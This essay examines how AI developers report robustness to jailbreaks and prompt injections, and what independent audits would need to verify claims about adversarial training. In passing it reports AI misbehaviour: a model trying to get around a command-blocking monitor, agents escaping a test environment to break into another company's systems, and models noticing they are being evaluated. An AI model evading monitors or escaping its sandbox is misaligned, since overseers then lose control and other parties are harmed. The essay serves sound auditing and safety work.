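OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra on attacks from GPT-Red, as it had done with GPT-5.6, and tested it against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared the same month. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects Gemini when it works as an assistant in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps.

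| Test | Adversarial training disclosed? | Compared with | Safeguards outside the model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | Yes, with attacking models | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Off | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red's injections | Yes, with GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside injection benchmark | Yes, with GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | On for Astra | Gray Swan, a red-teaming company |
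| Claude Opus 5.5, injections | Yes, on injections in tool results | Claude Opus 5 | Off | Anthropic |
| Gemini in Workspace, injections | Yes, on variants of known attacks | The same product without the defence under test | On | Google |

None of the comparisons between releases uses a control model. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways besides its adversarial training, including its pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol had also already trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

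OpenAI is fairly careful about this in the body of the card, where it says it believes Astra's high refusal rates reflect its robustness training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the card's opening summary for a wider audience. It mentions the new training techniques and the improved robustness in one sentence, without that qualification.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in its model card. This could be true even if Opus 5.5 had not improved at all. Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. This is consistent with the card's report, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, that early versions obeyed instructions in pasted text.

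Robustness can also fall from one release to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI said it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. Such a change can restore a refusal score without making a model better at recognising disguised requests, so readers should also check the over-refusal results.

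The tests of Astra and Gemini differ in how hard they made the attacker's job.

| Test | Attacks kept out of training | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Half of them | No | Scored prompt by prompt |
| Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | All of them | Yes | Several budgets |
| Astra, GPT-Red's injections | Not stated | Probably | Averaged over all queries |
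| Astra, outside injection benchmark | Not stated | No | Up to 15 |
| Gemini in Workspace | Some generated variants | Not stated | Not stated |

In describing these tests, neither OpenAI nor Google names the judge that decided whether an attack had succeeded.

### The jailbreak scores

For the fixed jailbreak test, attacking models wrote prompts meant to get past earlier GPT models. The table shows how often three models refused. The last column gives the lowest score Astra could have had on the held-out half of the prompts.

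| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, held-out half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI points out that the older models' low scores are expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those models.

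The held-out half is more informative because it came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI didn't use in training. OpenAI publishes only one score for both halves together. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if every failure was in the held-out half, it failed on only 5.4% of that half. Astra's resistance therefore extends beyond the attackers it trained against, at least for fixed prompts. How far it extends depends on how different the held-out attacker's strategies were from those attackers' strategies.

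In the multi-turn test, the attackers could adapt to the model's answers, and a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This result is the best evidence in the card that Astra resists unfamiliar jailbreaks.

OpenAI warns that some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may occur because it tends to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones. Over-refusal is a less likely explanation for Astra's scores, because OpenAI found that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than earlier models.

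### Tracing an injection score to its source

The original card reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in content an agent reads, compared with 96.23% for the baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol. The baseline figure matches an August report, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which gave Sol's average attack success rate as 3.77%, equivalent to resisting 96.23% of attacks.

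The attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction, or 3.56 percentage points. Both figures are averages over all the queries sent to the defending model, not the share of scenarios an attacker eventually breaks. A model that resists 99 attempts and fails on the hundredth would therefore count as 99% robust.

If every scenario were equally hard and the attacker learned nothing from earlier attempts, 100 attempts would break 19% of scenarios against Astra and 98% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither condition is likely to hold, so the true figures could be quite different. The number of attacks also matters, because 0.21% is about two successes in 1,000 attacks but 210 in 100,000, and the card's text doesn't give it.

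The injection tests are GPT-Red's automated evaluations, introduced with GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red also supplied training attacks for Astra. OpenAI mentions a held-out attacker for jailbreaks but not for these tests. The score is good evidence that Astra resists GPT-Red's injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. It is weaker evidence of how well Astra resists other attackers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

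Gray Swan's benchmark provides some evidence about other attackers. It contains 1,810 attacks selected from red-teaming competitions held earlier in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally hard, these figures would imply success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a 3.5-fold reduction from Sol to Astra.

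This is a real improvement, but far smaller than the 18-fold reduction on GPT-Red's attacks, even though Astra had its safeguards on. The different scenarios and Astra's exposure to GPT-Red may each explain part of the gap. Readers would also need to know whether OpenAI had received any of the 1,810 attacks before it trained Astra, since companies did receive attacks from the 2025 competition.

Secondhand figures need extra care. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, took the 97.13% figure from a blog's analysis of an OpenAI report, so a reader would have to check the report to find out what the percentage measures.

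Tests also change under the same name, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of a test. The Astra card first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a command-blocking monitor in 5% of test runs. An appendix added 19 days later gave 7.3% for the same model, because OpenAI had slightly updated the test.

### The model and the product

The product customers use includes more than the model. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers that screen for dangerous content and with later detection of misuse. A product can also limit which files an agent may open and require the user's approval before the agent sends a payment. Adversarial training changes the model, so tests of the whole product may not show its effect.

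SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with requests for help in evading biological screening. With the classifiers off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, although earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused in similar tests. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the product alone would have missed the regression in the model itself. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

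The reverse can also happen, where a more robust model doesn't make the product more secure. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 malicious emails to the office assistant. Without adversarial training, the model would obey 200 of them, and a filter catches 180 of those, so 20 attacks succeed. Training reduces the number the model would obey to 100. If the filter still catches 90% of those, 10 attacks succeed. But if the model learned to resist only emails that the filter was already catching, 20 attacks still succeed, even though the model's own attack success rate has halved.

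A tester can separate the two effects by running the control model and the trained model both with and without the outer safeguards. The Astra card reports this kind of comparison, though between two releases. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace apps, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, which instructs the agent when to ask for the user's approval.

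| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points |
| With the policy, as users get it by default | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points |

Both rows are accurate, and they answer different questions. The first shows how much better the new model behaves without the policy, and the second is closer to what a customer gains by upgrading. (These tests measured mistakes more than resistance to attackers, but the same design works for prompt injections.)

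Product names can blur the distinction further. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. If jailbreaks in those fields succeed less often against Fable, the difference is due to the safeguards, because both products had the same training. Safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic set Fable's classifiers cautiously, so they would continue to block some of these requests.

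### What evidence from use can add

Google's defence of Workspace shows how attacks found in practice can feed back into training. Google collects new attacks from its own red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers rewarded for reporting weaknesses, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, and sort it by technique and impact. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which Google uses to train and test its defences.

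Outside reports bring in ideas that nobody at the company had. A bug bounty can reveal a new attack strategy, and an incident report can show what an attacker did after taking control of an agent. Monitoring shows which known attacks reach real users and how often. One confirmed report disproves a claim that an attack never works. A month without reports is much weaker evidence, because victims may not notice a successful injection, and monitors built around known attacks may miss new ones.

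Reported attacks can fall for reasons other than adversarial training. Suppose reports of hijacked office assistants drop from 40 a month to 20 after the developer releases an adversarially trained model. The developer may have added a filter in the same month or cut the reward for reporting bugs. Attackers may have moved to another company's assistant, or fewer customers may have connected their email.

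When Google learns of a new attack on Workspace, it can change a setting to filter out a pattern of text or require the user's confirmation, which is faster than retraining a model. These changes will often take effect first, so the number of successful attacks may already have fallen by the time a hardened Gemini model reaches users.

Gavish reports that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions has lowered the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures. Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on Workspace apps with that defence on and then off. This is a better comparison than one between releases, and it works well for a filter. Adversarial training can't be turned off once a model is trained, so measuring its effect in the same way would need a control model trained without it.

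When Google retrains its classifiers, it divides its generated attacks into training and validation sets. This is a fair test only if all the variants of an attack go into the same set. Gavish also reports that the new process generates 75% more synthetic data, but that figure doesn't measure how many more strategies the data covers.

A developer can get better evidence from deployment by first releasing the adversarially trained model to a random half of accounts and keeping the filters the same for everyone. Any difference in successful attacks per million tasks would then come from the model. If the other accounts keep the current model, nobody is less protected than before, but the comparison again measures the effect of everything that changed between the two models, not just adversarial training.

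Developers can also replay real tasks in a simulation. OpenAI did this with 50,319 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the difference of 24 has a standard error of about ten, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The flags covered misbehaviour in general, such as exceeding the agent's authority, but a developer could replay emails containing real injections in the same way.

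Replayed tasks are still not quite natural. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 4.76% of them and Astra's in 8.83%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three models showed this awareness, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why developers keep attacks private

Developers have good reasons not to publish working attacks. Attackers could use them, and an attack that one model has learned to resist may still work on others. The template from the 2025 competition, for example, beat nine models. Test cases taken from real conversations can contain private information. Published prompts also end up in training data, which makes them much less useful for testing. Releasing a strong attack generator such as GPT-Red is even riskier, because it can produce new attacks.

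Because of this secrecy, readers have to trust the developer's labels. They can't check whether 1,810 attacks represent hundreds of strategies or a few reworded many times, or whether "held-out" attacks resemble the training data. In an earlier study by the PIPETTE researchers, some held-out attacks did.

However, much of what the reports omit would not help an attacker. OpenAI could publish Astra's refusal rates separately for the held-out half of the jailbreak prompts. It could also report the share of injection scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke, the judge's error rates on each model, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same safeguards as Astra in Gray Swan's test. Google could publish the success rates behind its statement that Gemini has improved.

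## What independent verification requires

An independent auditor can check a developer's private information without publishing it, much as a financial auditor reads a company's accounts but publishes only an opinion on them. To check a claim about adversarial training data, the auditor has to determine whether the model is as robust as the developer states, whether the adversarial data caused the improvement, and whether the tested model is the one customers use.

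### The access each question needs

| Question | Minimum access | Access that gives a firmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model as robust as stated? | Many queries to the finished model, with and without its outer safeguards | Token probabilities, gradients and permission to fine-tune |
| Did the adversarial data cause the improvement? | The trained checkpoint and a control checkpoint | Training records, a random sample of the data and the right to rerun a training stage |
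| Is the tested model the one in use? | Queries to the product and to the tested checkpoint | Signed evidence from the hardware that runs the product |

Outside testers usually get query-only (black-box) access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence of how a system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

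*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With queries alone, they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. They can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

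Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, records and the developer's internal test results.

The argument for white-box access is weaker for text than for images, because gradients are less useful for finding text attacks. Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with white-box attacks, though white-box attacks find different failures. The argument for outside-the-box access is much stronger here, because querying a finished model cannot show how it would have behaved without the adversarial data. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can judge an attempted fix better when they have the fine-tuning data and both the old and new weights.

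More queries can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting a developer who substituted the model's response to a different input.

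None of the three tasks measured robustness to attack, so the trade-offs may be different for adversarial training. But the results suggest that an auditor can do a lot with queries unless the auditor suspects the developer of manipulating the answers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

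### An audit in order

The auditor and the developer first agree on the claim in writing. The agreement should name the attacker's knowledge and budget, the control model, the product settings, the smallest improvement that counts, and what the auditor may publish. The auditor should choose the methods, because otherwise the developer can restrict the investigation, as in a case Goyal and colleagues describe. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven agreed questions, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

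The developer then commits to the models and the data. A simple way to do this is to hand over cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The developer should supply hashes for the trained checkpoint, the control checkpoint and both training datasets. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends a signed record that also covers the training code, software versions, settings, random seeds and logs, all tied to the hash of the finished model. Hashes can show that the files haven't changed since the commitment, but not that they are what the developer claims.

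The auditor builds the secret tests only after the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the same order, so that a developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The tests should include new attacks, harmless requests that resemble attacks, and ordinary tasks. The auditor should run them where the developer can't watch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data, so an attack that has passed through a developer's servers is a poor choice for the next audit.

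Next, the auditor runs the full search for attacks separately on each of the two checkpoints. A developer who trained five control models and supplied the weakest would make the adversarial data look more effective than it is, so the auditor should ask for a list of every control run and choose one at random.

The auditor also inspects a random sample of the adversarial data. The auditor must pick the items after the developer has committed to the whole collection. The developer can organise the hashes in a tree, which lets the auditor confirm that each revealed email belongs to the committed collection without seeing the rest. A program running on the developer's machines can search the whole collection for close copies of the secret tests.

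Next, the auditor reruns the adversarial stage on a small scale, training one group of models on adversarial emails and another on ordinary ones, all from the same starting checkpoint. This is feasible for fine-tuning, which took Chen and colleagues only hours. For a much larger model, the auditor may have to use less data or a smaller model from the same family.

Finally, the auditor publishes the methods, the results and the limits of the access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what the auditors could see. The auditor should also name the exact checkpoint and settings that the conclusion covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should lapse automatically when the conditions behind it change.

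### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the office assistant claims that attackers can break the assistant on at most 10% of tasks within ten attempts, that the developer's 20,000 adversarial emails account for at least ten points of the improvement over the control model, and that the training reduced benign utility by no more than three points. The auditor prepares 600 independent attack tasks and 600 ordinary ones, and fixes the decision rules before seeing any results. The table shows invented results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

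| Check | Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The whole interval is below 10% | Attacks break 42 of 600 tasks, or 7.0% (5.2% to 9.3%) | Confirmed |
| Difference from the control | The whole interval is above 10 points | The control fails on 132 tasks, a difference of 15.0 points (11.7 to 18.3) | Confirmed for these two checkpoints |
| Benign utility | The interval rules out a loss of more than 3 points | A loss of 0.5 points (−1.4 to 2.4) | Confirmed |
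| Data sample | The whole interval for wrong target answers is below 5% | 6 of 300 are wrong, or 2.0% (0.9% to 4.3%) | Confirmed |
| Small training comparison | The whole interval is above zero | A difference of 9 points (3 to 15) | The data helped |
| Model identity | Every signed hash matches | 60 of 60 customer sessions match | Confirmed for most sessions |

The interval for the difference from the control comes from paired results, in which attacks succeeded against only the control on 102 tasks and against only the trained model on 12. For the small training comparison, the auditor trained three models on 2,000 adversarial emails and three on 2,000 ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded on 12%, 10% and 14% of tasks against the models trained on adversarial emails, and on 20%, 23% and 20% against those trained on ordinary emails. The interval for this comparison allows for variation between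 training runs as well as between tasks.

The auditor can report that the assistant is as robust as stated and that the adversarial data made it more robust. The claim of at least ten points is less secure because it depends on a control checkpoint that the developer supplied. The auditor's own training comparison was too small to determine the size of the effect.

If the interval for the small comparison had included zero, the auditor could still have confirmed the assistant's robustness, but the rerun would not have supported the developer's explanation for it. If the interval for robustness had run from 8% to 12%, the auditor would have called the claim unproven. The auditor would have called it false only if the whole interval had been above 10%.

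Sampling limits the other two checks as well. A strategy that makes up 1% of the adversarial emails has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 300, so the auditor could miss rarer ones. Even if all 60 sampled sessions match, a different model could be answering almost 5% of customers.

### Proofs of training data

A developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests to catch this. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and gives the auditor a transcript containing the checkpoints, the code and the training data in the order it was used. The auditor then checks whether each segment of data could have produced the next checkpoint.

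The cheapest test relies on memorisation. A language model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on, so the following quantity jumps at the next checkpoint and then fades:

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text

If the developer skipped some of the declared data, too few of the texts will show the jump. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. By checking 1% of the training data, they could distinguish a complete segment from one missing as little as 5% of its data.

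A dishonest developer might also look for a false dataset that fits the checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data. The developer hashes every item, joins the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get the seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering one item produces an entirely different order, so the checkpoints will no longer match.

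These tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. The auditor can also retrain a few suspicious segments and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones, which takes more computation.

The main weakness is that these checks can miss undeclared data. The memorisation test can't find texts that the auditor doesn't know about, and retraining finds them only in the segments the auditor picks. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If a developer had secretly added copies of some public test attacks to one of them, an auditor who retrained four at random would have had a 22% chance of picking it. Large additions may leave visible traces in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments. This gap is serious because adversarial examples are often a small share of a model's training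 data.

Checking the control model should be easier, because the auditor knows which emails it shouldn't have seen and can check whether it memorised them. The auditor would need the intermediate checkpoints. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), tests of whether a model trained on a specific record can't reliably confirm or refute this.

Choi and colleagues' protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the full training data isn't known in advance because it includes the model's attempts. This excludes much of the recent work on adversarial training, including self-play. An auditor might instead rerun randomly chosen parts of the training, a method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes for checking developers' accounts of their training. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to save the attacks, the model's attempts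 and their scores.

A newer method records evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the weights and data at every update, links the fingerprints in a signed chain, and replays a random sample of updates to check them. An auditor with access to the model and data can later check whether the developer used or left out a particular text. For a two-billion-parameter model, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

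That would be a modest burden for a check on whether public test attacks entered the training data. But a search for matching fingerprints would presumably miss a reworded attack, so the auditor still has to look for similar texts in the data itself. The practical version of the system also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines.

Cryptographic proofs need less trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing private information. *OVIG* (2026) describes such proofs as still resource-intensive and difficult to use for routine training of large models. *zkLLMPoT* reduces the work by proving only how the finished weights perform on sequences that the auditor chooses. Proving the parts of the calculation it covers took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131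 seconds for one with 13 billion. This method could help verify a test result on a committed model, but it does not cover the training steps.

Even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't show what effect the data had. A developer might prove that a model trained on 20,000 malicious emails, but the model might have been just as robust without them. To measure the effect, the auditor also needs a control model trained without the emails.

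### Checking which model is in use

A company can serve a different model from the one it advertises, by accident or to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists smaller models from the same family, compressed or fine-tuned versions, and entirely different models as possible substitutes. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to weaker or compressed models when their systems are overloaded, without telling the people testing them.

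An auditor who can only query a product can compare its answers with those of the tested checkpoint, but an honest company can fail this test. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried six published identity tests on a coding service that really used the open model Qwen3.5-27B. When the service switched off the model's reasoning mode, which a provider may legitimately do, three of the six tests rejected it every time.

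Collecting more evidence makes this problem worse, because a larger test is better at detecting any difference, including a permitted one. Lu and colleagues address this by listing the permitted settings in the claim and rejecting the service only if none of them explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced their own test's false rejections from 68.6% of audits to 1.4%.

Slightly altered versions of the claimed model are harder to detect. One substitute in the study was a copy of Qwen3.5-27B altered to remove its tendency to refuse. An existing test called MET did worse than chance at distinguishing this copy from the original, even after the researchers adjusted the test for all the permitted settings. CertClaim detected the copy by combining several kinds of evidence.

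An auditor of adversarial training would face a similar problem. The easiest substitute for an adversarially trained assistant is the same assistant before that training, and the two may answer ordinary requests almost identically. The auditor can include some secret attacks among the queries, since the two assistants' answers to those should differ most.

Secure hardware offers more direct evidence. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither can see what the other loaded. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the product on similar hardware,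 the system checks that the model has the same hash.

The prototype is too slow for a demanding audit. It ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to save memory, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. On one machine, the prototype would take about 19 days to run an audit of 600 tasks with ten attempts each and 500 tokens per attempt. It also cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in security could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary processing.

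Users of such a system have to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack some of these environments. The signed statement also shows only that the test ran as described, so a model can get a perfect, verified score on a test that is too easy.

### Who does this testing now

Two government bodies, AISI in the UK and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the leading companies' models before release. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and CAISI has much less. Among private testers, METR studies dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research focuses on deception, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well models resist jailbreaks.

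These bodies mostly test finished models. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data or even basic documentation of training. Evaluators usually get a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. In the deepest collaborations known to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators also saw some internal documents and some of the model's reasoning, tested versions trained without refusals, and interviewed one staff member.

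None of these testers appears to have published a comparison between a commercial model and a control trained without its adversarial data. SecureBio's comparison of several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest, but its tests weren't designed to show which training data caused the differences between the variants.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests finished models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers only single text prompts, not agents or longer conversations. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret and stores the evidence for authorised auditors to review. The same arrangement could be used to measure the effect of adversarial data if a developer submitted one checkpoint trained with the data and a control trained without it.

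Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks or months, relies mainly on queries and the company's own statements, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors at that level see part of the training data and repeat some of the company's own tests, so they could begin to examine the effect of adversarial training. The third level adds full access to the models and training data, along with proofs of training, and the fourth is meant to detect determined deception. Neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

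### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, this includes measures against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail. The Act doesn't define how much robustness is enough, and Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. An ordinary office assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

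Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Council of the EU gave final approval to simplified AI rules on 29 June 2026, according to a press release cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Anyone relying on Article 15 will need to check the amended Act for the date that applies to their system.

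Separate duties cover general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most assistants. Developers must document how they trained and tested each model. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale, they must also carry out and document adversarial testing.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could help investigators obtain a control checkpoint if one exists, but the Act doesn't require developers to train one.

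The Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further on outside testing. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must arrange independent external evaluations, including after release, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. The Code makes allowances for models similarly safe to one already assessed. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed it by January 2026.

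The main American guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that organisations evaluate and document how secure and resilient their systems are. It also recommends involving independent assessors or staff who didn't build the system. A 2025 NIST report defines types of attack and defence, including adversarial training. These definitions can help an auditor and a developer agree on terms.

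The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two relevant kinds of standard. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can be certified as meeting them. Certification is evidence about the company's procedures, not about how often attacks on a particular model succeed. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including mathematical proofs.

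A developer could therefore comply with all of these rules and standards without ever measuring what its adversarial data contributed.

### Independence, payment and secrecy

Developers usually choose their auditors, and sometimes pay them. An auditor who reports that the adversarial data made no difference might lose the next contract or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues point to the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron's accounting fraud came to light.

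Recommended safeguards for auditors' independence include payment that doesn't depend on the findings, a rule against lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit, and a waiting period before people who move between developers and auditors can work on audits involving their former employer. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its income. That limit may be too strict for AI, because there are so few leading developers.

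Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for verification instead. Insurers have a reason to want accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence yet about which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. For adversarial training, it would also help if the company that sells attack data to a developer didn't also test whether the data worked, since it has an interest in a good result.

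Developers most often object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. This concern is reasonable. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Access to adversarial data could also leak working attacks.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking anything away, either by sending tests to run on the developer's computers or by working at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that secure arrangements can support deeper access, but also a gap between what is possible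 and what companies have put in place.

Secure arrangements are still at an early stage for AI. Anthropic and AISI have tried one system in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trial used only small models that weren't in commercial products. In the meantime, an auditor could read a sample of 300 attacks in a locked room and leave with only a table of strategies and error rates.

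Developers can also object to the cost, especially of training a control model they will never sell. This objection is reasonable when a full-size control must be trained from scratch, but much weaker when the control can start from a saved checkpoint.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. If the office assistant's developer won't provide any control checkpoint, the assistant could still receive a favourable finding on robustness, but the auditor should publish the claim about the adversarial data as unverified and state that the developer withheld the evidence.
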